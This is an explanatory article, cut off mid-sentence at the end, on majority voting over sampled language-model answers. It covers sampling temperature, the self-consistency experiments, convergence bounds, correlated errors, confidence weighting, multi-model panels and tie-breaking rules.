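# Majority voting over sampled language-model answers as a decision rule

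## What does majority voting over sampled answers do?

In majority voting, a program sends a language model the same prompt many times, say forty, extracts the final answer from each response, and returns the most common one. Researchers usually call the method self-consistency when the responses contain written-out reasoning. It is strictly a plurality vote, because the winning answer only needs more votes than any other answer, which can be well under half of the total.

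The method requires no second model, no extra training and no correct answers to check against. It does depend on the responses differing from one another. A language model's responses to the same question can differ because the model generates text by random sampling.

### Why one prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes several ways to choose the next token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.2 is chosen about one time in five. Once two responses differ by a single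 token, the model continues each from different text, so they can reach different answers. Here, a *sample* means one complete response generated by sampling.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}.$$

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ the first token has a probability of about 67%. At $T = 0.5$ this rises to 87%, and at $T = 2$ it falls to 51%. Low temperatures therefore bring sampling close to greedy decoding, while high temperatures make unlikely tokens more probable. Xiao and Zhu note that higher temperatures make the responses more varied but may lower the average quality of their reasoning. Developers often limit this drop by sampling only from the few most probable tokens.

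Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't remove all the variation between answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order slightly changes how the results are rounded. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that tiny rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning. A developer who wants varied samples would normally raise the temperature rather than rely on these differences, but not every provider still allows that. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, which the company launched in October 2026,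 can fail with an error if they set the temperature.

### Counting the votes

Given varied samples, the rest is ordinary programming. The program draws $N$ samples from the same prompt, extracts the final answer from each, counts how many samples gave each answer, and returns the answer with the largest count. If the extracted answers are $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the result is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

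Each term in the sum is 1 if sample $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The "arg max" is the answer with the largest total. An answer's *vote share* is its count divided by $N$.

Extraction matters because long samples rarely match word for word. The vote counts only the short answer at the end of each sample and ignores the reasoning before it, so a careful argument and a lucky guess each get one vote. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, similarly notes that the model uses the image when it writes each sample, but the counting step does not use the image.

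Here is an invented count for an arithmetic question with ten samples, one of which broke off before reaching an answer:

| Final answer | Samples | Vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | 40% |
| 26 | 3 | 30% |
| 14 | 2 | 20% |
| None readable | 1 | 10% |

The program returns 18, although only four of the ten samples gave that answer. A stricter rule would return no answer. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, the vote returns a label only if more than half of all the responses contain it. Otherwise it returns no decision, which the study scores as a mistake.

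Unreadable responses stay in the denominator there. Other researchers, including Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, leave them out. Under a plurality rule, leaving them out cannot change the winner, only its share, which here would rise from 40% to 44%. Under a strict-majority rule, it can change the outcome, because five votes out of nine are a majority but five out of ten are not.

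The table describes ten samples, and another ten would give somewhat different numbers. Both sets would come from the same *answer distribution*, which gives the probability of each final answer for this model, prompt and sampling setting. The most probable answer is the *modal answer*, which need not be correct.

### The 2022 experiments

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as "self-consistency". It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The standard practice was to decode one such response greedily. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 responses at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 and took a majority vote over the answers. They averaged the results over ten runs.

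"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" reports tests of majority voting on four models: UL2, LaMDA, GPT-3 and PaLM. In the best-known result, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% with a single greedy response to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. UL2, the smallest model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on the same benchmark. PaLM's gains outside arithmetic were mostly smaller, for instance from 79.0% to 80.7% on a set of commonsense questions.

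Sampling forty responses takes far more computation than generating one, so voting should also be compared with other ways of using many responses, as Wang and colleagues did. With LaMDA on GSM8K, they shuffled the worked examples in the prompt forty times, decoded each version greedily, and voted over the results. This reached 19.2%, against 27.7% for voting over forty samples from one prompt and 17.1% for a single greedy response. With a version of GPT-3, they also tried keeping the sample to which the model gave the highest probability, which helped much less than voting over the same number of samples. The gain therefore seems to come from variety in the reasoning together with the vote, and the extra computation alone does not explain it.

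Giving some samples more weight than others did not help either. When PaLM's votes were weighted by each response's length-adjusted probability, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, about the same as with equal votes. Without the length adjustment, accuracy fell to 59.9%. One reason to expect problems with such weights is that a probable response already appears more often among the samples, so weighting it by its probability counts that advantage twice.

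As an explanation, Wang and colleagues hypothesized that different sound ways of solving a problem all lead to the same answer, while faulty reasoning can go wrong in many ways and so tends to produce many different answers. One of their examples asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. PaLM's greedy response subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. Two of its samples reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

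The vote can beat greedy decoding in such a case. Suppose, for illustration, that the faulty route has a probability of 0.4 and the two sound ones 0.3 each, and that the first token settles which route the model takes. Greedy decoding follows the most probable route and returns 40 every time. Across many samples, 25 gets about 60% of the votes because the count adds the two sound routes together. Researchers call this "marginalizing" over reasoning paths. Lowering the temperature to $T = 0.25$ would raise the faulty route's share from 40% to 61%, and the vote would go to the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K fairly steady across the settings they tried, so such reversals may be uncommon, or they may cancel out over a whole benchmark.

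The hypothesis requires only that the correct answer be more common than any single wrong one, as it would be in the table above if 18 were correct. Voting can therefore succeed even when the model is right less than half the time. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher on questions where more of the samples agreed, which fits their hypothesis. But this is a pattern across questions, and on individual questions most samples can still share the same mistake. Later studies have found that voting can lower accuracy in such cases.

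The 2022 scores are now out of date. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a vote over 32 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which is 360 times smaller than PaLM-540B, scores 84.3% on GSM8K. The benefit of voting can also be much smaller today. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports that a vote over 64 samples from the newer Qwen3-8B raised the average score on its tests from 50.0 to 52.2. These tests differ from Wang's, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but an 18-point gain can't be taken for granted. The method remains in wide use. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counts it among the most common ways to apply extra computation to a model's answers, and *Semantic Voting* (2025) lists several methods that also use the vote to train models.

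### Voting as a decision rule

A *decision rule* is a procedure that maps the available information to one chosen answer or action. Majority voting is a decision rule that takes the list of extracted answers and chooses the most frequent one. It can therefore be compared with other rules, and decision theory usually compares them by expected utility.

*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

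$$EU(\text{action}) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, U(\text{action}, s),$$

where $s$ runs over the ways the world might be. Take a food company that must either release a batch or hold it back. The batch is clean with a probability of 90% and contaminated with a probability of 10%. Releasing a clean batch is worth 10, releasing a contaminated one is worth −200, and holding the batch is worth −2 in either case because of the delay. The expected utility of releasing is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11, and that of holding is −2. A rule that maximizes expected utility holds the batch, even though the batch is very probably clean.

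Hariri and colleagues apply the same vocabulary to language models. They assign utility to the output of the whole procedure, after sampling and counting. On reasoning benchmarks, utility often depends only on whether the answer is correct, and they connect voting to expected utility in this special case. Utility can also be a graded score.

### Voting on a fact and voting on an action

The company in the example could ask a model whether the batch is clean or whether to release it. The program would count the votes the same way in either case, but the first vote would be about a fact and the second about what to do.

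If the prompt contains the laboratory results and the costs, ten samples might each conclude that the batch has a 90% chance of being clean. All ten would answer "clean" if asked whether the batch is clean. If asked what to do with it, all ten would answer "hold", provided that they weigh the costs correctly. The two votes are consistent, but if code releases every batch voted clean, the company will do something that none of the samples would have recommended. Going from "clean" to "release" requires a second decision rule, which somebody has to choose with the costs in mind.

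Using the vote share as the probability when computing expected utility does not fix this, because the share only measures how often the model gives an answer. How likely that answer is to be true needs separate evidence. In the example, the answer was "clean" in all ten samples, so the vote share is 100%, but the probability reached in each sample was 90%. Using 100% gives the release an expected utility of 10, which makes it look safe.

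Voting on the action avoids the extra step, since each sample can take the consequences into account before it answers. But the program then receives only ten words, each "release" or "hold", with no record of the reasons behind them. A "hold" could be due to the risk of poisoning customers or to a missing signature. The result is also harder to check. A laboratory can establish later whether the batch was clean, but a clean batch doesn't prove that releasing it was a sensible risk. The accuracy gains that Wang and colleagues measured all come from questions with an answer key, so they are evidence about voting on facts. They apply to actions only to the extent that the samples also weigh the consequences well.

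Language models increasingly act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. Hariri and colleagues allow for this by letting the checkable part of a response be a sequence of actions as well as a final answer. Counting exact matches works less well for action sequences, because two samples may follow the same plan through slightly different steps. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Soft-SC, a variant for long agent tasks that replaces the plain count with scores based on the probability the model assigns to each response.

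## Do more samples make the vote more accurate?

Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return the answer the model gives most often. This improves accuracy when that answer is correct and reduces it when that answer is wrong.

### The vote settles on the modal answer

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability $p$ and answer B with a smaller probability $q$. As the number of samples grows, the vote shares approach these probabilities, so A ends up ahead of B. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove the general result that, for a fixed question with a single most probable answer, the winner of the vote converges to that answer with probability 1, whether or not it is correct.

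Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, give the rate. After $N$ samples, the chance that B has at least as many votes as A satisfies

$$P(\text{B ties or beats A}) \le e^{-N(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2}.$$

The derivation is short. Score each sample +1 if it gives A, −1 if it gives B and 0 otherwise, so that B has drawn level when the scores add up to zero or less. For any positive number $t$, the probability of that event is at most the average value of $e^{-tS}$, where $S$ is the sum of the scores. Because the samples are independent, this average is a product of $N$ equal factors:

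$$\left(p\,e^{-t} + q\,e^{t} + 1 - p - q\right)^N.$$

The factor is smallest when $e^t = \sqrt{p/q}$, where it equals $1-(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$. Since $1-x$ never exceeds $e^{-x}$, the bound follows.

With $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.3$ and 100 samples, the bound is just under 0.08. This is conservative, since a normal approximation puts the actual chance near 0.013. Halving a small lead roughly quadruples the number of samples required, so with $p = 0.35$ and $q = 0.30$, the same bound of 0.08 requires about 1,300 samples.

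If A is correct, the bound limits how often B can keep the vote from choosing A, and adding the bounds for all of A's rivals limits the total chance of error. The same bound limits how often the vote can be right if B is correct instead. In the example with 0.5 and 0.3, a single sample would then be right 30% of the time, while a vote over 100 samples would be right less than 8% of the time.

Bay and Yearick looked for this levelling off in public records of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, which had answered 500 competition maths problems 256 times each. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The vote reached 45% by about 64 samples and then barely moved, even though at least one of the 256 samples was correct on 88% of the problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from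 problems where most samples were wrong but split among different answers.

How much the wrong answers agree can matter more than how many there are. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) describes a pool of responses to one question that includes twelve wrong ones. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all twelve agree and 97.8% of the time if all twelve differ. Single-sample accuracy is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to predict how accurate the vote will be.

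### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for adding votes comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and voters who are each right with the same probability $p$, independently of one another. If $p$ is above one half, the majority of an odd-sized jury is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right rises towards 1 as the jury grows. If $p$ is below one half, that chance falls towards 0.

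Three voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time, and 101 such voters do so about 98% of the time. Aksu (2026) states in *Odds Law* that if $n$ voters are each right with probability $p$ above one half, the majority errs with probability at most $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$. By this formula, 231 voters at 60% are enough to be 99% sure of a correct majority, while at 51% about 23,000 are enough.

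Real juries rarely meet the independence condition, since jurors hear the same evidence and talk to each other. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that responses drawn from one fixed model, with the same prompt and settings, do meet it once the question is fixed. The theorem then holds exactly for a yes-no question, with $p$ as the model's chance of answering that particular question correctly. If $p$ is below one half, adding samples therefore makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

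### Independent samples, correlated errors

Researchers often describe a model's samples as sharing errors. This is consistent with the samples being independent, because samples that are independent on each question can still be strongly correlated over a set of questions.

On half the questions in a hypothetical yes-no test, each sampled answer has a 0.9 chance of being correct. On the other half, the chance is 0.3. The table shows how often a majority vote is correct.

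| Samples | Easier half | Harder half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 57.7% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 7.8% | 53.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

On this test, the model is right 60% of the time on average, but its majority-vote score approaches 50% as the number of samples grows. The score would approach 100% if every question had a 60% success rate, but none does. Condorcet's theorem applies to each half of the test separately, so more votes push accuracy toward 100% on the half the model usually gets right and toward 0% on the half it usually gets wrong.

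Two samples drawn for a randomly chosen question are correlated. If the first is right, the question has a 75% chance (0.45 / 0.60) of coming from the easier half, so the second is right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. If the first is wrong, the chance that the question is from the easier half is 12.5%, and the second is right with probability 0.375. The correlation is the difference between these two probabilities, 0.375. The first result helps predict the second only by indicating which half the question came from, so someone who already knew the half would learn nothing from it about the second.

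Bay and Yearick give the general formula. If $\theta$ is the chance of a correct sample on a question drawn at random, and $s$ is its average over questions, then

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{s(1-s)}.$$

In the example this is 0.09 / 0.24 = 0.375. Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with an *effective number* of independent observations:

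$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.375, ten samples of one question are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and adding more samples cannot raise that number above about 2.7.

"Worth" here refers to variance. The effective number measures how precisely the samples from one randomly chosen question reveal the model's average accuracy on the test, and Bay and Yearick warn that it does not limit how well the vote chooses an answer. Suppose that on a second invented test the model has a 0.75 chance of answering correctly on 80% of the questions and no chance on the rest. The average is 0.6, the correlation is 0.375 and the ceiling is 2.7 effective samples, as on the first test. Yet with endless voting, accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, whereas on the first test it fell to 50%. The result depends on how many questions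 have the correct answer as the model's most common answer.

On the 500 maths problems, Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between samples within a problem (about 0.0007), as independence requires. Across the problems of GSM8K and the harder benchmark MATH, in records with up to 10,000 samples per problem, the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.61. For estimating a model's average score, 10,000 samples of one problem therefore carry about as much information as two samples from different problems, so the way to improve the estimate is to add problems.

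Mixed difficulty also explains why the accuracy of a vote over a benchmark can change smoothly as samples are added, even though the vote on each question approaches certain success or certain failure. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) derived this pattern from the same kind of model in *Reasoning in Token Economies*. Average accuracy can also rise and then fall. If each sample has a 0.9 chance of being correct on half the questions and a 0.45 chance on the other half, accuracy rises from 67.5% with one sample to 69.9% with five, then declines towards 50% as more are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues (2024) with showing that a mixture of easy and hard questions can produce such reversals.

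For a single question, the risk that the vote misses the modal answer shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, but a large benchmark contains some questions where the modal answer is only slightly more likely than the next one. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, shows that the error of voting over whole datasets follows a slower power law, and that a fixed total number of samples reduces error more when difficult questions get a larger share. Extra samples make the vote more likely to pick the modal answer, but they cannot change which answer is modal.

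### Losses on most questions, a gain on average

Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample on each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna drew predictions from 47 of the questions and publicly committed to them before testing them on the other 151, where they all held.

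Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and on 65.7% for Llama. It still slightly raised average accuracy over the benchmark, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Both results can be true because the losses and gains differ in size. A question that the model answers correctly in 10% of its samples can lose at most ten points of accuracy, while one that it answers correctly in 40%, with its errors spread over the other three options, can gain sixty. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

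The two percentages also depend heavily on how difficult the questions are. After voting, Qwen still answers about 63% of GPQA Diamond questions incorrectly. On nearly all of those questions, a few of its samples are right, so a single sample has some chance of being correct, and voting removes that chance. Any model with such low accuracy would show a high rate of harm by this measure. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. Voting was still mildly worthwhile for someone who cares only about the total score.

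A program could do better if it knew which questions to vote on. Choosing the best number of samples for each question with hindsight would have given an accuracy of 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Bahuguna estimates that these upper limits are a few points too high, because the study used the same samples to choose the number and to measure the resulting accuracy. The study also tested two automatic filters, or gates, that work without the correct answer.

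The first gate drew eight samples, returned their most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, no better than always voting over 64. The gate had little room to improve accuracy because an answer with six votes out of eight will usually win among 64 as well. Its main benefit was that it used fewer samples, about 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

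Agreement among samples was a poor guide to accuracy. On questions where at least three quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Sasahara and colleagues give a general reason to be cautious about relying on agreement. On a yes-no question, a 70–30 split is exactly as likely from a model that is right 70% of the time as from one that is wrong 70% of the time.

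The second gate averaged entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, over the whole response and triggered a vote only when the average was high. This gate also did not change accuracy. Bahuguna traced the failure to the averaging, because only one of the roughly 600 tokens in a typical response was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

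### Too few samples, or the wrong modal answer

A vote can also go wrong because it has too few samples to find the modal answer. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, presented November 2026) compared a five-sample vote with a single greedy response on two maths benchmarks, using standard and compressed versions of two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. Depending on the setting, voting turned a right answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of the problems and a wrong answer into a right one on 4% to 12.5%. Overall, voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 percentage points in seven of the eight settings and lowered it by 3 points in the eighth.

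That loss is six problems out of 200, and each setting was run only once, so it could be chance. The individual reversals are more informative. In 80% to 90% of the harmful ones, the winner had at most two of the five votes. A lead that small is weak evidence of which answer the model gives most often, and another five samples might well have produced a different winner. More samples would settle such a vote, but the winning answer could still be wrong.

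Other errors persist however many samples are drawn. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examines tasks in which a model plans a workflow, a sequence of steps that use software tools. When the researchers repeated the sampling with Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong workflow won again on 24 of 25 tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, a correct workflow came within two votes of the winner on only one of 18 tasks where a wrong workflow had won. Many of the wrong workflows that won were well-formed but contained a subtle mistake, such as a poor choice of tool.

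### Does longer reasoning make errors more alike?

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing them with ordinary models usually shows little about voting, because the two kinds also differ in training data, size and other ways. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off without changing the model. The main comparison covers two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on five mathematics and multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model answered each problem eight times in each mode.

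Althoubi measured how likely two wrong samples are to give the same wrong answer. For a problem with $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give answer $a$, this is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If three of four wrong samples give 12 and the fourth gives 15, then 6 of the 12 ordered pairs of wrong answers match, so the value is 0.5. High values are bad for voting because the wrong votes gather on one answer, which can then outvote the correct one.

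Thinking raised the value in all ten comparisons of benchmark and model size. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. The model errs on different problems with and without thinking, which could have distorted the comparison, so Althoubi repeated it on problems where the model made at least two errors in each mode. Nine comparisons had enough such problems, and thinking raised the value in all nine.

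But thinking also made errors rarer. Althoubi counts a problem as at risk when fewer than half of its samples are correct. On average, 36.9% of problems were at risk with thinking off and 13.6% with it on. Voting made the result worse on no more than 0.2% of the problems that the models mostly got right. On at-risk problems, voting found the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for other models, a difference that could be due to chance.

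The two effects roughly offset each other. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and a perfect score, for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. The reasoning models started closer to a perfect score, so they gained 1.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the non-reasoning models.

Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors explain why Bahuguna's agreement gate failed. They may contribute, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. Within the Qwen3 pairs, agreement also separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better when thinking was off.

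### Giving confident samples more weight

Confidence-weighted voting gives more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident, which can be tried when many samples repeat an error. Weighting by probability had not helped PaLM in 2022. Althoubi tested a wider range of signals, including the probability of the answer, the length of the response and a separate prompt asking the model to check its work. Of the 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks, none beat plain majority voting by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the fourteen or so expected by chance.

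Weighted and plain votes returned the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. In the smaller Qwen3 model, one signal, a high probability for the final answer, correlated with correctness when thinking was off but with error when it was on.

Another measurement by Bahuguna suggests why confidence helps so little. For each of Qwen2.5-7B's samples on GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna compared the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most probable option. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the odds typically favoured the chosen letter by hundreds of millions to one. Apparently the preceding reasoning has almost completely determined the answer by the time the model writes it down.

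Across the whole benchmark, these odds carried some information about correctness, exceeding a high threshold in 82% of the correct samples and 76% of the incorrect ones. But Bahuguna found no detectable difference between correct and incorrect samples for the same question. A weighted vote compares only samples for the same question, so a signal that separates easy questions from hard ones would not help it.

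Other signals may do better. Bahuguna notes that earlier work on Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency found signals that distinguished right from wrong samples of the same question. Bahuguna also cites an experiment in which Iwase and colleagues (2026) cut chains of reasoning short and had the model finish them again. Correct chains led back to their original answer more often than incorrect ones in all twenty combinations of model and benchmark. Althoubi's negative result also covers only weighting, with eight samples per problem, and not methods that discard the least confident samples.

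### Votes from different models

Polling different models instead of sampling one model repeatedly should make the errors less alike. To test how much this helps, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a panel of nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model voted once per item, judging, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

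On the first of three datasets, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of votes, nine judges then provide as much information as $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39)$, or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

Unlike the ceiling for repeated samples of one model, the accuracy lost to this correlation has been measured directly. Kohli simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, with some allowance for each item's difficulty. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel scored 72.0%, about the same as its best member (71.8%). On the other two datasets, the panel fell 14 and 8 points short of independent voting, and the best single judge beat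 it by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

Some of these shared errors may be disputes about the answer key, since human annotators often disagree on such items. Comparison with the best judge is also a demanding test, because in practice nobody knows beforehand which judge that will be. Still, using judges from different developers did not come close to providing nine separate opinions.

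### How far the small-model results carry over

The convergence result holds for any model, but the rates of harm vary with how often the modal answer is wrong, which is seldom for a strong model on a familiar kind of test. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test and voted over five samples. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got about 98% or 99% right with a single response, so voting could do little good or harm, and it added less than two points. When these models were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer all five times.

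Harder material gives a similar result. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash on judgments about contracts, such as whether an agreement permits copying. Voting over three identical requests changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in either direction. For each of 93 further contracts, each model answered one question twelve times, with some variation in the layout of the request. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same label every time on 76 contracts. Six of those labels were wrong, and no vote over the responses could have corrected them. The same was true of eight of GPT-5.6 Terra's 72 unanimous labels and eleven of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 77.

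Agreement was more informative here than in Bahuguna's study. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 92% of the contracts where it gave the same answer every time, compared with 85% of its responses overall. Agreement is still a limited safeguard, because the errors that strong models make tend to be consistent. Bahuguna reports that Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several equivalent wordings. The models were right about nine times in ten, but 60% of their errors recurred in at least 80% of the wordings.

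Two other reported effects are larger but deserve less weight. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that a vote over five samples raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on GSM8K from 78% to 90% and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78% to 74.3%. The test had only 100 problems and capped responses at 1,024 tokens. The starting scores are also suspiciously low, since even a 1.5-billion-parameter model does better with a vote on the same benchmark. Cut-off responses or faulty answer extraction may explain both changes. Althoubi cites a study by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Students ran those experiments separately and did not record the exact model versions. They found that shuffling the answer options cut the vote's accuracy from 50% to 29%, which suggests that many samples had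 agreed on a position in the list, a plausible source of false agreement.

There is little direct evidence about the case that matters most, a frontier model answering questions it gets right about half the time. Bahuguna tried to extend the GPQA study to three reasoning models, but one was unavailable and the other two often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Althoubi's experiment suggests that better reasoning leaves fewer questions on which voting can do harm, but that the wrong samples are more likely to agree on those that remain.

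## What happens when answers tie or are worded differently?

Two answers can get the same number of votes, and the counting formula doesn't determine which one wins. Every voting program therefore has a tie-breaking rule, even if its programmer never thought about one. The program also needs a way to identify which responses give the same answer. If it compares text exactly, it counts votes for "1/2" and "0.5" separately.

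### Rules for breaking ties

Many programmers count votes with Python's standard Counter tool, whose most_common function lists items from most to least frequent. According to the documentation of Python's *collections* module, items with equal counts appear in the order in which the program first encountered them. For the letters of "abracadabra", the list starts with a (five times), then b and r (twice each), with b before r because it appears first in the word. The documentation described the order of items with equal counts as arbitrary until a 2019 revision, *bpo-36057 Update docs and tests for ordering in collections.Counter*.

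A voting script in AReaL, a training system from inclusionAI, breaks ties by choosing the answer that appeared first. The voting library scorio does the same, as does DSPy, a toolkit for building programs around language models, in a copy of its code on Hugging Face. Each tied answer is equally likely to win under this rule if the samples are independent and the program keeps them in the order it requested them. If the program instead stores responses as they finish, answers with short chains of reasoning have an advantage.

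Other programs break ties by alphabetical or numerical order. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that assigns billing codes to medical visits. If seven runs return 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4, the system picks 2 because it comes before 4 in the sorted list. Whenever the correct value ties with a smaller one, this rule returns a value that is too low.

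Such a bias may have little effect on a benchmark score. Bahuguna first wrote that ties in the GPQA votes were broken at random, then found that the code broke them alphabetically. Over 5,000 repetitions with random tie-breaking, Qwen's accuracy with 64 samples ranged from 36.2% to 38.3%, a range that includes the published figure of 36.9%. Alphabetical tie-breaking made little difference because the program had shuffled the options, so the correct answer was about equally likely to be A, B, C or D.

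A program can also break ties using the model's probabilities. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) add up the log probabilities of the tokens in each tied answer and choose the answer with the highest total. This rule tends to favour short answers because each token adds zero or a negative number. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, the researchers ask the model to choose among the tied answers.

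*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) also lists the options of reporting that there is no consensus or drawing more samples until one answer leads. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) compares any of these rules with a random choice among the tied candidates. The expected score of a random choice is the candidates' average score, so a rule improves on chance only if it tends to pick better-than-average candidates.

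### How often votes tie

If two answers are equally likely, four samples can come out in 16 equally likely orders. Six of these contain two votes for each answer, so the vote ties 37.5% of the time. Ten samples tie 24.6% of the time, and forty still tie 12.5% of the time. Ties become rare much faster when one answer is clearly more probable. If the probabilities are 70% and 30%, four samples tie 26.5% of the time and forty samples only 0.4%.

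An odd number of samples rules out ties only if there are two possible answers. With three or more answers, five samples can split 2–2–1. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), votes over 50 samples tied in 7.5% of runs on AIME, an American mathematics competition with open-ended numerical answers, but in 0.8% of runs on GPQA's four-option questions.

With two possible answers and a fair coin for ties, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as one vote fewer. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q = 1-p$, and a program adds one vote to an odd number, $2m-1$. The new vote can change the result only if one answer leads by a single vote and the new vote goes to the other, which produces a tie. The chance that a correct lead is lost in this way is

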